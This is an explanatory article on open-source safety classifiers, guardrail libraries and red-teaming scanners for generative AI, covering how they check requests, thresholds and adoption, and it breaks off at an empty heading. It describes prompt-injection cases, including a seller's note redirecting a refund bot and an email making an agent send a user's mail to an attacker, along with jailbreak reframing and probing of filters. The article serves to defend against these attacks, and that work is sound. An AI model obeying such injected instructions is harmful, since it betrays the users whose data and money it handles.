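# Open-source safety tools for generative AI and whether they make deployed systems safer

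## What open safety tools are and what the dispute is about

Open safety tools are safety software, classifier weights, test data or written policies that anyone may download, inspect, run and change. Large companies such as Meta, OpenAI and NVIDIA publish them, as do start-ups and non-profits, nearly always free of charge. They are meant for developers who build products on generative AI models, usually models that another company trained. These developers want to keep their products from producing instructions for violence, leaking personal data or taking unauthorised actions.

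Most of these tools work on the product around the model and leave the model itself unchanged. Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. The maker of the underlying language model has trained it to refuse some requests, so a customer who asks how to poison a relative will probably get a refusal, but the same customer may get further by asking for a scene in a crime novel. To catch such requests, the pharmacy can run a second, smaller model that reads every question and answer and blocks the ones that break the pharmacy's rules. Refusal training hardly matters when another customer asks for her neighbour's prescriptions. The pharmacy can prevent that leak by letting the chatbot open only the record of whoever has logged in, because if it can open every record, someone will eventually get it to reveal another customer's. An employee who reads the logs may also notice one account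 trying forty phrasings in an evening, a pattern that isn't visible in any single exchange.

The pharmacy's chatbot is a deployed system, which means a model together with the application, filters, permissions and monitoring through which people use it. A safeguard is any measure, inside the model or around it, that makes a harmful output or action less likely. The pharmacy is the operator, which runs the system and can switch its safeguards on or off.

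François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, describe a growing recognition that safety is at least as much a property of the system as of the model. In *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta's researchers make a similar case for agents, which are models that act as well as talk. They argue that neither fine-tuning nor filters designed for chatbots fully cover the risks once a model edits production code or acts on what it reads in emails and web pages. Systems can also differ when they use the same model. Opper, a company that resells access to models, lists several hosts for one Meta model on its *Muse Glimmer 30B* product page. Under "abuse monitoring", one host's entry is "No classifier" and another's is "On by default". Monitoring does not necessarily block anything, but a safety result from one of those hosts would be a poor guide to the other.

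### Four kinds of release, and who pays for them

The term "open safety tool" covers four different things. One is the safety classifier, a model that labels a prompt, an output or an action as allowed or not allowed under a policy. Meta's Llama Guard 4, a typical example, is a 12-billion-parameter model that reads text and images and returns "safe" or "unsafe" with a list of any categories violated (NVIDIA, *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*).

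A guardrail library is code that runs checks around a model and decides whether to pass, change, block or escalate a message. LLM Guard, from the security start-up Protect AI, has 15 checks for prompts and 20 for responses, according to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*. Some libraries are mostly a convenient way to use someone else's classifier. For example, Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a wrapper that passes prompts and responses to Meta's model.

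Before release, testing tools send a system many adversarial inputs and record which ones produce failures. Cankurt points out that a team using only Garak, one such tool, leaves its live product unprotected, because Garak finds weaknesses but doesn't block anything. The fourth kind, datasets and written policies, includes benchmark questions, guides for developers and lists of harms. The classifier Llama Guard, for example, uses a 14-category list from the industry consortium MLCommons, so it has no category for harms missing from that list.

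Why give any of this away? Meta's stated aim, which Willison, in *Announcing Purple Llama*, quotes, was to "level the playing field for developers". There is a commercial reason as well. Most closed models that developers reach through a company's servers come with some filtering built in, as François and colleagues note, whereas a developer who downloads an open model has to assemble the filtering alone. A company that wants people to adopt its downloadable models therefore gains by giving away the filters too. The partners that The Decoder lists for Meta's 2023 release include AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, which sell chips, and AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which rent out computing. All of them earn money when developers run models themselves. (That is an inference from their business, and they may well have had other reasons.)

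Online platforms adopt open safety tools mostly to save money and to depend less on outside vendors. François recounts in *Launching ROOST* that Discord came to favour open tools after it lost access to Smyte, an outside moderation service, and quotes the social network Bluesky on the "hundreds of tools and millions of dollars" that established companies spend on safety. Cinder, which sells safety software, said it expected to use the shared components to serve its own customers. Legal duties are another motive, since the EU AI Act and the laws on child sexual abuse material can require developers to control a system's inputs and outputs.

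### An open tool is not an open-weight model

Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from a related dispute about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not their code and data are public. Meta's Muse Glimmer is a recent example. Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, objects that the model falls short of full open source because Meta withheld the training data and other components, as Saini (2026) reports in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*.

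Someone who holds the weights of a chat model can retrain it until it stops refusing, or run it without a filter. Neither step requires an open safety tool, so withdrawing these tools would not restore the refusals. Publishing a safety classifier also does not give anyone a new model for writing harmful text. A chat model stripped of its refusals is therefore evidence against releasing the chat model's weights, but very little evidence against releasing the filter.

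Developers freely combine open tools with closed models and closed tools with open models. François and colleagues mention PAPILLON, an open tool that removes private data from queries before they reach a closed model, and Mistral's moderation service, a closed tool that can guard an open model. Llama Guard is both an open tool and a model with downloadable weights, so an attacker can keep a private copy of the filter to practise on. That concern is about the openness of the tool itself, and it needs its own evidence.

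### What counts as a default

Writers on this subject use "default" loosely. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* discusses making open tools "the default foundation" of online safety, and Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived* calls LLM Guard "the default". Both mean something like the usual choice. Strictly, a default is the setting that applies unless someone changes it, and most open safety tools are not defaults in that sense.

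It helps to grade them:

- **On unless disabled.** The safeguard runs from the first request, and the operator has to act to stop it. The built-in filters of closed services usually belong here.
- **Shipped but off.** The code is already on the machine but does nothing until someone enables it. Installing LLM Guard brings in all 35 of its checks, and none runs until the developer names it in the program.
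- **Separate download.** The developer has to learn that the tool exists, fetch it and connect it.

Meta's tools are in the last grade. Tech Jack Solutions' *Mastering Llama Safety and Guardrails* (2026) says that none of them is part of the base model and that developers must add them themselves. NVIDIA's page for Meta's newer model, Muse Glimmer, likewise asks deployers to do their own safety evaluation and "add appropriate guardrails".

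Whether a safety tool is on by default depends on the system as well as the tool. A programmer who downloads a Llama model at home has to download Llama Guard separately to use it. If a hosting company places Llama Guard in front of the same model, it is on for every customer unless disabled. An open tool becomes a default only when someone between the publisher and the user builds it into the system.

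### From Stable Diffusion to Muse Glimmer

In the earliest well-known case, the safety tool was initially on by default. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable weights, in August 2022. The accompanying software included a filter that blanked out pictures it labelled as sexual, but users could switch it off, and did.

Tools for language models followed in December 2023, when Meta announced Purple Llama. It included the first Llama Guard classifier, a set of cybersecurity tests called CyberSec Eval, and a 27-page guide to responsible use. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, welcomed the classifier but complained that the guide mentioned prompt injection only once and described it wrongly. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, so that the model carries them out. More than a year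 later, François and colleagues still listed weak defences against prompt injection among the main gaps in open tooling.

Their paper came out of a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy people that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. The two organizations had already taken a side in their open letter of October 2023, which called openness "an antidote not a poison" and drew more than 1,800 signatures. The paper's authors include staff of Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It is a good source for what advocates of open tools believe and find missing, but a weaker one for whether the tools work.

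Columbia also incubated the best-funded organisation in the field, ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that launched on 10 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) names as founding partners Discord, Google, OpenAI, Roblox, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and four philanthropic bodies: the Knight Foundation, AI Collaborative, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and Project Liberty Institute. It reports that ROOST raised more than $27 million for its first four years. François, ROOST's president and the first author of the Columbia paper, gives $28 million and lists a second group of launch partners that includes Microsoft, GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla, Bluesky and Wikimedia; Meta is in neither group.

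ROOST first focused on child safety on online platforms, with free software to detect, review and report abuse material. This work extends beyond generative AI, and some of ROOST's tools will never be used with a chatbot. ROOST's connection to generative AI became closer in late 2025, when it and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of classifiers with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. McKay explains in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* that these models take the operator's own written policy as input at the moment of use, whereas older classifiers have a fixed policy trained into them.

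Meta, meanwhile, released new versions of its own tools in 2025, including Llama Guard 4, the attack detector Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaFirewall, a guardrail library for agents. In April 2026 it released a closed model, Muse Spark, which *Life After Llama* treats as a turn away from open weights. Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which is designed to run on a laptop, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026).

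Meta still offers its safety tools, but signs of active work on them are harder to find. In late June 2026, Meta's GitHub page marked the code for Llama 3 and Code Llama as archived, but not the Purple Llama collection. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a documentation page that was still up in August, presents the detector as a companion to the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models. The last LlamaFirewall release listed on PyPI (2025), the public index of Python software, is version 1.0.3, from 29 May 2025. Piwheels' *llamafirewall* (2025), which tracks the same package, showed nothing newer in May 2026. Meta can change code without publishing a new package, so this doesn't prove that work has stopped. Prompt Guard 2 is a text classifier, so it can screen prompts for any model, including Muse Glimmer. But it learned from attacks already known when Meta trained it, and attackers have had time since then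 to develop new ones.

Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, the company behind LLM Guard, and the library's public repository became read-only on 9 July 2026, according to Ben, whose employer sells a competing product. Anyone can still install LLM Guard, and volunteers have started a continuation, *LLM Guard Rails* on PyPI, which has fixed security holes in the original. ROOST promises that gpt-oss-safeguard "can never be withdrawn". An open licence does keep the existing copy available, but it doesn't oblige anyone to update it.

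### The dispute

Supporters argue that open tools give decent safeguards to developers who could not have built their own. Some critics reply that people can learn from the same releases how to defeat or remove safeguards. Others think the main harm is false assurance. They argue that operators, customers and regulators trust a system because it uses a well-known filter, and that many systems come to share that filter's weaknesses.

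These views can each be right about some systems, and the disagreement comes down to three questions of fact.

The benefit that supporters claim depends on developers using the tools and leaving them on. If hardly any of them install a separate download, the benefit is small, however good the classifier is.

Judging how much harm the tools stop requires two numbers, the detection rate (the share of harmful items that a tool flags) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags). False positives matter because they tempt operators to turn a filter off, for example when a pharmacy's filter blocks a worried parent's question about doses. The amount of harm stopped may also differ between casual misuse, meaning harmful requests made with little effort, and a determined attack by someone with skill and time.

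The dispute is also about the marginal effect of openness, which is how much releasing a tool openly adds to what an attacker could do if it were kept closed or never built. An attacker who downloads a copy of the pharmacy's filter can test thousands of phrasings in private. Without a copy, he can still try them on the live chatbot, but more slowly and with some risk that an employee reads the logs.

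## How the tools check a request and test a system

Suppose an online shop runs a chatbot that can look up orders and issue refunds. A customer writes that her blender arrived cracked and asks for her money back. Her message first goes through an input filter. The chatbot then retrieves some documents, and the model drafts a reply and may call the refund tool. An output filter checks the draft, and a log records the whole exchange.

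At the input check, a safety classifier screens the message before it reaches the chatbot's model. The blender message passes. If somebody asks for bomb-making instructions, the classifier labels the request unsafe, and the guardrail library that called it sends a stock refusal instead of forwarding the question. The library may also do simpler tasks here, such as deleting a card number that the customer pasted in by mistake.

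The chatbot next retrieves the shop's refund rules, the order record and perhaps a note from the seller. Any of these could carry a prompt injection. A dishonest seller might write a note telling the model to refuse every refund on his goods, and the model might follow that instruction because it receives the note and the customer's message as one stretch of text. A detector such as Meta's Prompt Guard 2 can scan the documents, but only if the developer sends them to it, and many simple set-ups check only what customers type.

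While the model generates its reply, the shop relies on whatever safety training the model's maker provided. But the model can't issue a refund itself. It writes a structured request (refund, order number, amount), which the shop's own program carries out. The program can first check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the amount doesn't exceed the price, and that nobody has already refunded the order. A few lines of ordinary code can check these facts in a database more dependably than a classifier can from the wording.

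At the output check, a classifier scans the draft for harmful text, and a pattern matcher scans it for private information such as another customer's address. The log doesn't block anything, but it would show if one account repeatedly reported broken products.

Testing tools have no place on this route, because the developer runs them before launch.

### A list of harms and a threshold

The 2023 paper *Llama Guard* describes the four parts of each call to the tool: a list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, the conversation, and the format of the answer. The answer begins with the verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". The two sides of a conversation need separate verdicts. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is harmless, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, which counts as criminal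 planning.

To train the first version, the researchers took opening prompts from a dataset that Anthropic had published and had a Llama model write replies. Their in-house red team, people whose job is to attack the company's own systems, labelled the resulting 13,997 pairs. During training the researchers also removed categories from the list at random and changed the labels to match, so that the model would judge only by the categories in front of it. The list is therefore less fixed than it looks, since an operator can delete a category or write in a new one. On a test set labelled under OpenAI's policy, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own list, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and 0.872 with a few examples added. (The measure summarises performance over all thresholds, and 1 is perfect.)

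Behind the one-word verdict there is a number. Before a language model writes a word, it gives every candidate word a raw score. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, turn the two scores that matter here into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(u) / (exp(s) + exp(u))

where u is the raw score for "unsafe" and s the raw score for "safe". The software flags the message if p reaches the threshold. Say a furious customer writes that he will burn the shop down unless he gets his money. If "safe" scores half a point more than "unsafe", p comes to about 0.38. A shop with a threshold of 0.3 blocks him, and a shop with a threshold of 0.5 lets him through. (A low threshold makes a strict filter, which is easy to get backwards.)

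Llama Guard prints the word "safe" or "unsafe" but not the probability behind it. To change the threshold, a developer has to derive that probability from the model's raw output, as *TWGuard* (2026) did. A developer who relies on the printed word is in effect using a threshold of 0.5.

The numbers below are invented, but real filters show the same pattern. The shop receives 10,000 messages a day, and 100 of them are harmful.

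| Threshold | Harmful messages missed (of 100) | Harmless messages blocked (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 198 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 594 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 stops 15 more harmful messages and wrongly blocks 148 more harmless ones, about ten for each harmful message stopped. Lowering it again to 0.3 stops only seven more and wrongly blocks about 57 harmless messages for each. That might be justified if the seven are about suicide and unjustified if they are insults.

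A tool's default threshold may suit one model but not another. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) covers Rebuff, an open tool that can use a GPT model to score prompts for injection. With one GPT model, Rebuff's default threshold of 0.9 caught 63.8% of attacks, while a threshold the researchers calculated caught 86.8% with slightly more false positives. With another GPT model, the same change raised the detection rate only from 88.5% to 91.4%.

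Thresholds that do well on benchmarks don't transfer easily to deployed systems. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in English and Southeast Asian languages, Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma had their highest F1 scores at a threshold near 0.1, well below the customary 0.5. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. But precision depends on how much of the traffic is harmful, and benchmarks contain a much larger share of harmful items than a shop's inbox does. The classifiers also gave ambiguous items scores close to 0 or 1, where the researchers had hoped for scores in the middle, so a small change in the threshold won't reliably catch the doubtful cases.

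When harmful content is rare, a larger share of a filter's blocks are mistakes, as Meta's figures show. In the original Llama Guard paper, about half the test prompts were harmful. The filter caught 86% of those, and 88% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. Meta's model card for the current Llama Guard 4, hosted by NVIDIA, reports that it caught 69% of harmful English outputs in an in-house test and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. If those rates held for a shop where 100 of 10,000 daily replies were harmful, the filter would stop 69 harmful replies and 1,089 harmless ones, so about 94% of its blocks would be mistakes. The real share of mistaken blocks is probably lower, because test sets tend to include harmless items that resemble harmful ones, while most customers ask routine questions, such as where their parcel is. Independent tests give different figures. *Safety-Flag* (2026)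 reports that four well-known classifiers missed between 11% and 50% of harmful items.

Changing the threshold doesn't help if people disagree about what counts as harmful. Qwen3Guard, an open classifier from Alibaba, has a strict setting that treats controversial content as unsafe and a loose one that treats it as safe. In Wang and Li's comparison, its largest version does better with the loose setting on one public test set, ToxicChat (an F1 of 82.8 against 68.9), and better with the strict setting on another, Aegis (91.4 against 76.0). The people who labelled the two sets evidently had different standards for what counts as harmful.

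### Classifiers that read the operator's policy

An operator using gpt-oss-safeguard writes a policy, and the model applies it to a piece of content and returns its reasoning and a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier has to infer the rule from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rule means retraining the classifier. The open models are based on the approach of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

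The shop might want to catch people who buy a dress, wear it to a party and return it as unworn. That breaks the shop's rules but hardly fits a list of violent crimes, hate and weapons. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy in four parts: an instruction, definitions of the key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and short examples of borderline cases. The shop would define a worn return and state that asking how to hide signs of wear is a violation, while asking about the returns deadline is allowed. The guide advises against words like "usually" and suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the model can handle about 10,000. The operator also specifies the format of the answer, which can be a bare 0 or 1, or a label with the rule number and a short justification.

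Writing such a policy well takes expertise that many developers lack. In March 2026 OpenAI published six ready-made policies for products that teenagers use (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, and the organisation everyone.ai advised on the policies.

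The policy on dangerous activities allows users to ask where to buy the allergy drug Benadryl, but not where to buy it for the "Benadryl challenge", an online dare to take too much of it. The distinction is sensible, but a teenager who leaves out the reason gets the answer. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point, not a guarantee of safety, and says they don't reflect the full extent of its internal rules.

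How well do the models follow a policy? OpenAI's main test gave them several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on all of them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports these results, along with F1 scores on two public test sets:

| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
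|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before safety training for this task) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

A model can score 46% overall and still be fairly accurate on each policy. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right about 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so readers can't calculate the accuracy on a single one. Comparing the rows is more informative. The extra training raised the larger model's score by about 14 points, but OpenAI's internal tool still did better than the one it released. On the public datasets the differences are small, and the smaller open model did as well as the larger one.

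OpenAI acknowledges two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it, particularly on complex risks, and its reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI doesn't say how many seconds the reasoning takes, but in its own systems it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that might matter and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. Sometimes the slow check runs after the user has seen the reply. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some of OpenAI's recent launches. A shop would need less hardware, since OpenAI says the larger open model fits on a single high-end graphics processor, an NVIDIA H100.

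The written reasoning makes decisions easier to review, but it isn't proof of why the model decided as it did. OpenAI warns that it can include invented content, even language that doesn't match the policy supplied. There is also some reason to worry that users could manipulate the classifier by addressing it directly. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make the model print a phrase that its instructions forbade. The smaller safeguard model resisted in 51% of cases, compared with 64% for the model that OpenAI built it from. The test used a chat setting, for which OpenAI doesn't recommend these models, so the result may not carry over to classification, although a filter in front of a chatbot also has to process text written by strangers.

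### Guardrail libraries, and checks that break

Connecting a guardrail library to a classifier can be fiddly because each classifier has its own input and output formats. *Introducing any-guardrail* presents a common interface that Mozilla.ai released to address this. A developer can switch classifiers by changing a name in the code and see which one suits the product.

Other libraries let developers program the checks themselves. With NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, developers can attach checks to the user's input, the course of the dialogue, retrieved documents, tool calls and the output. The shop's developer could write a rule that sends any mention of a legal claim to a human. Guardrails AI, from a start-up of the same name, uses small tests called validators, each of which checks for one property, such as the absence of phone numbers. For each validator, the developer chooses what the program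 does when the text fails. It can raise an error, cut out the offending part, repair it, ask the model to try again, or log the failure and let the text through.

ROOST's Osprey, a rules engine for online platforms, combines plain rules with a reasoning model, gpt-oss-safeguard. Keyword matches and numerical limits handle the clear cases, and a rule can call the model for ambiguous ones. According to OpenAI, Osprey then logs which rule called the model, which part of the policy the model returned, and the model's justification.

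Sometimes the classifier's server is down, or it takes ten seconds to answer when the program allows two. The developer has to decide what happens to the message in these cases. If the program lets it through, the filter "fails open", and the shop runs unprotected without customers noticing. A filter that "fails closed" blocks the message instead, so a brief outage at the classifier takes down the whole chatbot. A developer can make a filter fail open without realizing it. In a typical Python program, a timeout raises an error, which stops the request unless some code handles it. If customers complain about crashes and the developer adds code to ignore the error, messages go through unchecked whenever the classifier times out.

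Garbled answers cause similar problems. When Meta's researchers gave the Llama Guard task to a Llama 2 model without the special training, it produced only malformed output instead of "safe" or "unsafe". A program that blocks a message only when the model answers "unsafe" would have let every message through. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard works correctly only with its own message format.

### Testing tools: probe, response, score

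Most testing tools send the system a probe, which is a message designed to make it misbehave, and record the response. A scorer then decides whether the attack worked. The result is usually an attack success rate, which is 6% if 12 of 200 attempts succeed.

garak, an open tool from NVIDIA, groups its probes into families by type of weakness and scores the responses with matching detectors. Microsoft's PyRIT can also run longer attacks, in which a second language model reads each reply and writes the next message. Mozilla built its 0DIN scanner on garak and added a graphical interface, scheduled scans and comparisons between models. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* lists 179 community probes in 35 families. Six more come from a programme that pays researchers for new attacks. The paid edition adds nearly 500 probes that are not yet public,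 so a team using the free version tests mostly against techniques that attackers can already look up.

Language models vary in how they answer the same message, so garak normally sends each prompt several times. An attack with a success rate of only 5% will probably fail in a single test, but an attacker who tries it twenty times has a 64% chance of at least one success.

The scorer also makes mistakes. Some scorers look for keywords and count an attack as successful even if the reply only quotes the forbidden phrase while refusing. Others use a safety classifier, and if the same classifier guards the live system, the test will miss the attacks that get past the filter.

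The text of the refund bot's reply may be the wrong thing to score. The bot can answer politely while refunding the wrong person, or promise a refund without issuing one. The developer would do better to test a copy of the system with fake money and count the refunds it should not have paid. The standard probes won't do this on their own, because nobody outside the shop knows its refund rules.

### When the check has to judge an action

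The refund bot is a simple agent, so a safety check has to assess what will happen if the bot carries out the request. A filter for hate speech or sexual content is little help with that. SingGuard-NSFA, a family of four open models from the Chinese payments company Ant Group, is one attempt at such a check. Its developers explain the design in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026).

The models sort incoming requests into five kinds of threat: prompt injection, malicious code, theft of sensitive information, dangerous operations, and requests that waste computing resources. They also check the agent's output for hazardous content, such as destructive commands, and for leaked passwords and keys. The main check comes before the agent starts, since a deleted file or a completed payment can be hard to undo. The output check is meant to catch threats that come in later, such as through a retrieved document.

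Each model can either write out an analysis, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, or score the text without writing anything. To score it, the model processes the text once, and small add-on classifiers turn its internal representation into one score for each kind of threat. In the developers' example, a message overrides the agent's instructions and tells it to read stored passwords and send them to an outside address. The message scores above 97% for injection, theft and dangerous operations, and below 0.1% for the other two kinds.

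On a single NVIDIA A100 processor, the scores take 45 to 57 milliseconds and the written analysis takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds. An agent that handles a complaint in ten steps, with a check before and after each, needs twenty checks. These add one second to the customer's wait if each takes 50 milliseconds, but 72 seconds if each takes 3.6 seconds. The developers therefore use the scores for live traffic and the written analysis for later review.

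Covering a new kind of threat only requires training another small classifier, and the method also works on other companies' open models. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* reports that adding these classifiers raised Llama Guard 3's F1 by 17.6 points on one of the team's test sets. People outside Meta could add them only because Llama Guard 3 is an open model.

The published F1 scores are high, at least 94% on the team's own tests, but a model can have a high F1 and still flag many harmless items. On a set of 3,435 items that the team adapted from five public benchmarks, the largest model, in its fast mode, had an F1 of 91%. Its precision and detection rate imply that it caught 99% of the harmful items and also flagged about 37% of the harmless ones. The same calculation gives a false positive rate of about 5% on the team's own set of requests. The harmless items in the adapted set came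 from collections built to study attacks, so they are unlike ordinary customer messages. Even so, a shop would want to test the model on its own traffic before letting it block refunds.

*SingGuard-NSFA* also sets a narrow scope. Its models check only text, one request or response at a time. By the team's own count, they cover 8 of the 17 agent threats in one list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Nine claims for broken blenders in nine separate chats would each look innocent. A request to refund someone else's order can be worded exactly like an honest one, so telling them apart requires checking the shop's database.

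### What the developer still has to choose

Someone at the shop has to choose a policy. The shop can use Llama Guard's standard list as it is, or write its own policy and revise it when customers find gaps.

A tool can use more than one threshold. *PGuard* (2026), a classifier for text and images, has thresholds calibrated separately for each category of harm and for questions and answers, ranging from 10% to 99%. The shop could set a low threshold for self-harm, where a miss may lead to a death, and a high one for rudeness, which its staff can tolerate.

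Where to run a check depends partly on its cost and on how long users will wait. A fast classifier can check every message, document and reply, while a slow one can be limited to what the fast one flags or to conversations that have ended. Checking afterwards may be acceptable for an answer about delivery times, but a refund should wait until the check has finished.

How the system handles a failure can differ in the same way. If the classifier stops responding, the shop might let the chatbot keep answering questions about opening hours but send every refund request to a member of staff.

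## The case that open tools spread good defaults

Choosing policies and thresholds takes time and expertise, and a small operator may have neither. For example, a refugee charity's only programmer might be building a chatbot to answer questions about asylum. She could connect a language model to a web page in an afternoon, but she has never written a safety policy, and nobody else at the charity could check one.

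Supporters of open tools argue that most operators can't build good safeguards, and that a free tool cuts the cost of having them. In their view, the frameworks developers build on will then include the tool. Most developers keep whatever comes with the framework, so a charity's chatbot gets a decent filter even if nobody there thinks about filters. They also argue that outsiders find and fix faults in the tool, which improves every product that uses it.

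Advocates rarely set out the full argument. ROOST and Mozilla write mostly about cost. The fullest account of what openness itself contributes came from the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, held in San Francisco in November 2024.

### What the Convening argued

The organisers' position goes back to Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, an open letter from October 2023. Its signatories concede that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but they answer that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer. They want openness to support independent research, help regulators monitor large systems and make it easier for new companies to enter the field. Some signatories, such as Arthur Mensch of Mistral, had open models to promote, though others,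 such as the security writer Bruce Schneier and the journalist Maria Ressa, did not. The letter is about models, so its argument doesn't automatically extend to filters.

Twelve people spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background document for the Convening. The larger group then met to match harms with technical measures, list missing safety tools and discuss why developers don't adopt the existing ones. Participants came from companies, universities, civil-society groups and governments, including the US AI Safety Institute. The resulting paper, updated in April 2025 and published in June, includes no experiments on whether the tools reduce harm.

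François and colleagues give three reasons why openness should help. The first is scrutiny, since some closed services return a verdict without the probability behind it, and a tester then can't work out how the filter would perform at other thresholds. The second is local control, since a developer who runs her own copy of a filter knows that a vendor's update won't change it overnight. The third is that communities can set their own standards, which François and colleagues consider important because they think no model can be "aligned" for everyone.

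### What a free tool saves

ROOST's argument starts with small platforms. In Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025), Juliet Shen, ROOST's head of product, describes interviews with safety engineers who had to build the same essential tools from scratch at every company. Clint Smith, Discord's chief legal officer, complained that Snap, Reddit and others had built what Discord needed but kept it to themselves. When Twitter bought the moderation service Smyte in 2018, Discord and the other customers lost access half an hour after the announcement. Discord has since given away its rules engine, Osprey. *ROOST Announces Coop and Osprey*, from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, quotes a Discord director who argues that safety tools should be a shared foundation rather than a competitive advantage.

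Other groups make the same point about money and skill. Givens, Ruane and Bhatia, in *CDT Celebrates the Launch of the Open Source Tooling Initiative ROOST*, stress that small, non-profit and decentralised platforms find such tools especially hard to build. Mozilla's *ROOST* extends the claim to start-ups, charities and governments that use AI. (Mozilla has a stake here, since it gave a seed grant to the Columbia research that became ROOST.)

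This testimony is convincing about online platforms, but it only partly applies to chatbots. ROOST says it focuses on internal tools for organisations that host content. A platform can take down a bad post an hour after it appears, while a chatbot's filter usually has to decide before the user sees the answer. The platforms in these stories also employed safety engineers. The charity has none, so it is less able to build its own filter but will also have more trouble using a free one.

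A free licence removes the fee but not the work of using a tool. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* presents a free review tool that each organisation has to host and keep running itself. François and colleagues report that tools duplicate one another and often don't work together, which adds to development time. They also list the lack of clear guidance as a major hurdle to adoption. Developers struggle to work out which policies apply to them and which tool fits their product, language and country, and the participants wanted someone to write a practical "cookbook". A good cookbook might help the charity's programmer more than another classifier would.

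Mozilla makes a similar case for testing tools. It says it published its 0DIN scanner because many companies run AI products without a red team or a clear picture of their weaknesses. It argues that keeping the scanner private would make its own security team "marginally stronger" and the wider internet weaker. Mozilla offers a paid edition to teams that don't want to run the free scanner themselves, which suggests that it expects some organisations to find even free software too much work. Even if the charity runs the scanner, somebody still has to fix the problems it finds.

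### From a free download to a default

The argument is weakest when it assumes that a safety tool anyone can download will be on by default. François and colleagues list six agents and developer frameworks in a table, with "No" in the "Safety" column for all six, including LangChain, a popular set of libraries for building applications on language models. They also mention that the guardrail library Guardrails AI works with LangChain. That makes it easier to connect, but developers still have to download it separately.

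Companies can also launch commercial products without using freely available safety tools. François and colleagues note that Proxy, Convergence's web-browsing agent, came with no defences against prompt injection. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author, reported in March 2025 that a single malicious email could make Proxy summarise all the user's emails and send them to the attacker. Meta's Prompt Guard, a prompt injection detector, was by then free to download, though it might not have caught that email.

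A newer tool also has no effect unless developers add it to their systems. In July 2026, ROOST and the Quebec AI institute Mila released an early version of a filter for chatbot replies that might encourage young people to kill themselves. In Mila's announcement (2026), Shen describes ROOST's purpose as making safety technology "public by default", by which she means that anyone can get it.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on whether frameworks turn a filter on by default. Assume that harmful requests are spread evenly across operators and that the filter catches 70% of them. If frameworks used by 60% of operators turn the filter on by default, and 80% of those operators leave it on, it stops about 34% of all harmful requests. If it is a separate download that 5% of operators install and keep, it stops 3.5%. Even a perfect filter would stop only 5% in the second case, so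 getting a mediocre filter into a popular framework could do more good than improving its accuracy.

Many developers would probably keep a filter that came with the framework, because leaving a setting alone takes no effort, but François and colleagues offer no figures on this. They do give reasons to switch a filter off. It slows the system down, uses memory that a cheap phone may not have, and blocks harmless messages. The developers they heard from wanted to adjust thresholds and make exceptions. A default that allows such changes is more likely to be kept, since a programmer who gets complaints about blocked questions can loosen the filter instead of removing it.

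### Finding a fault and getting it fixed

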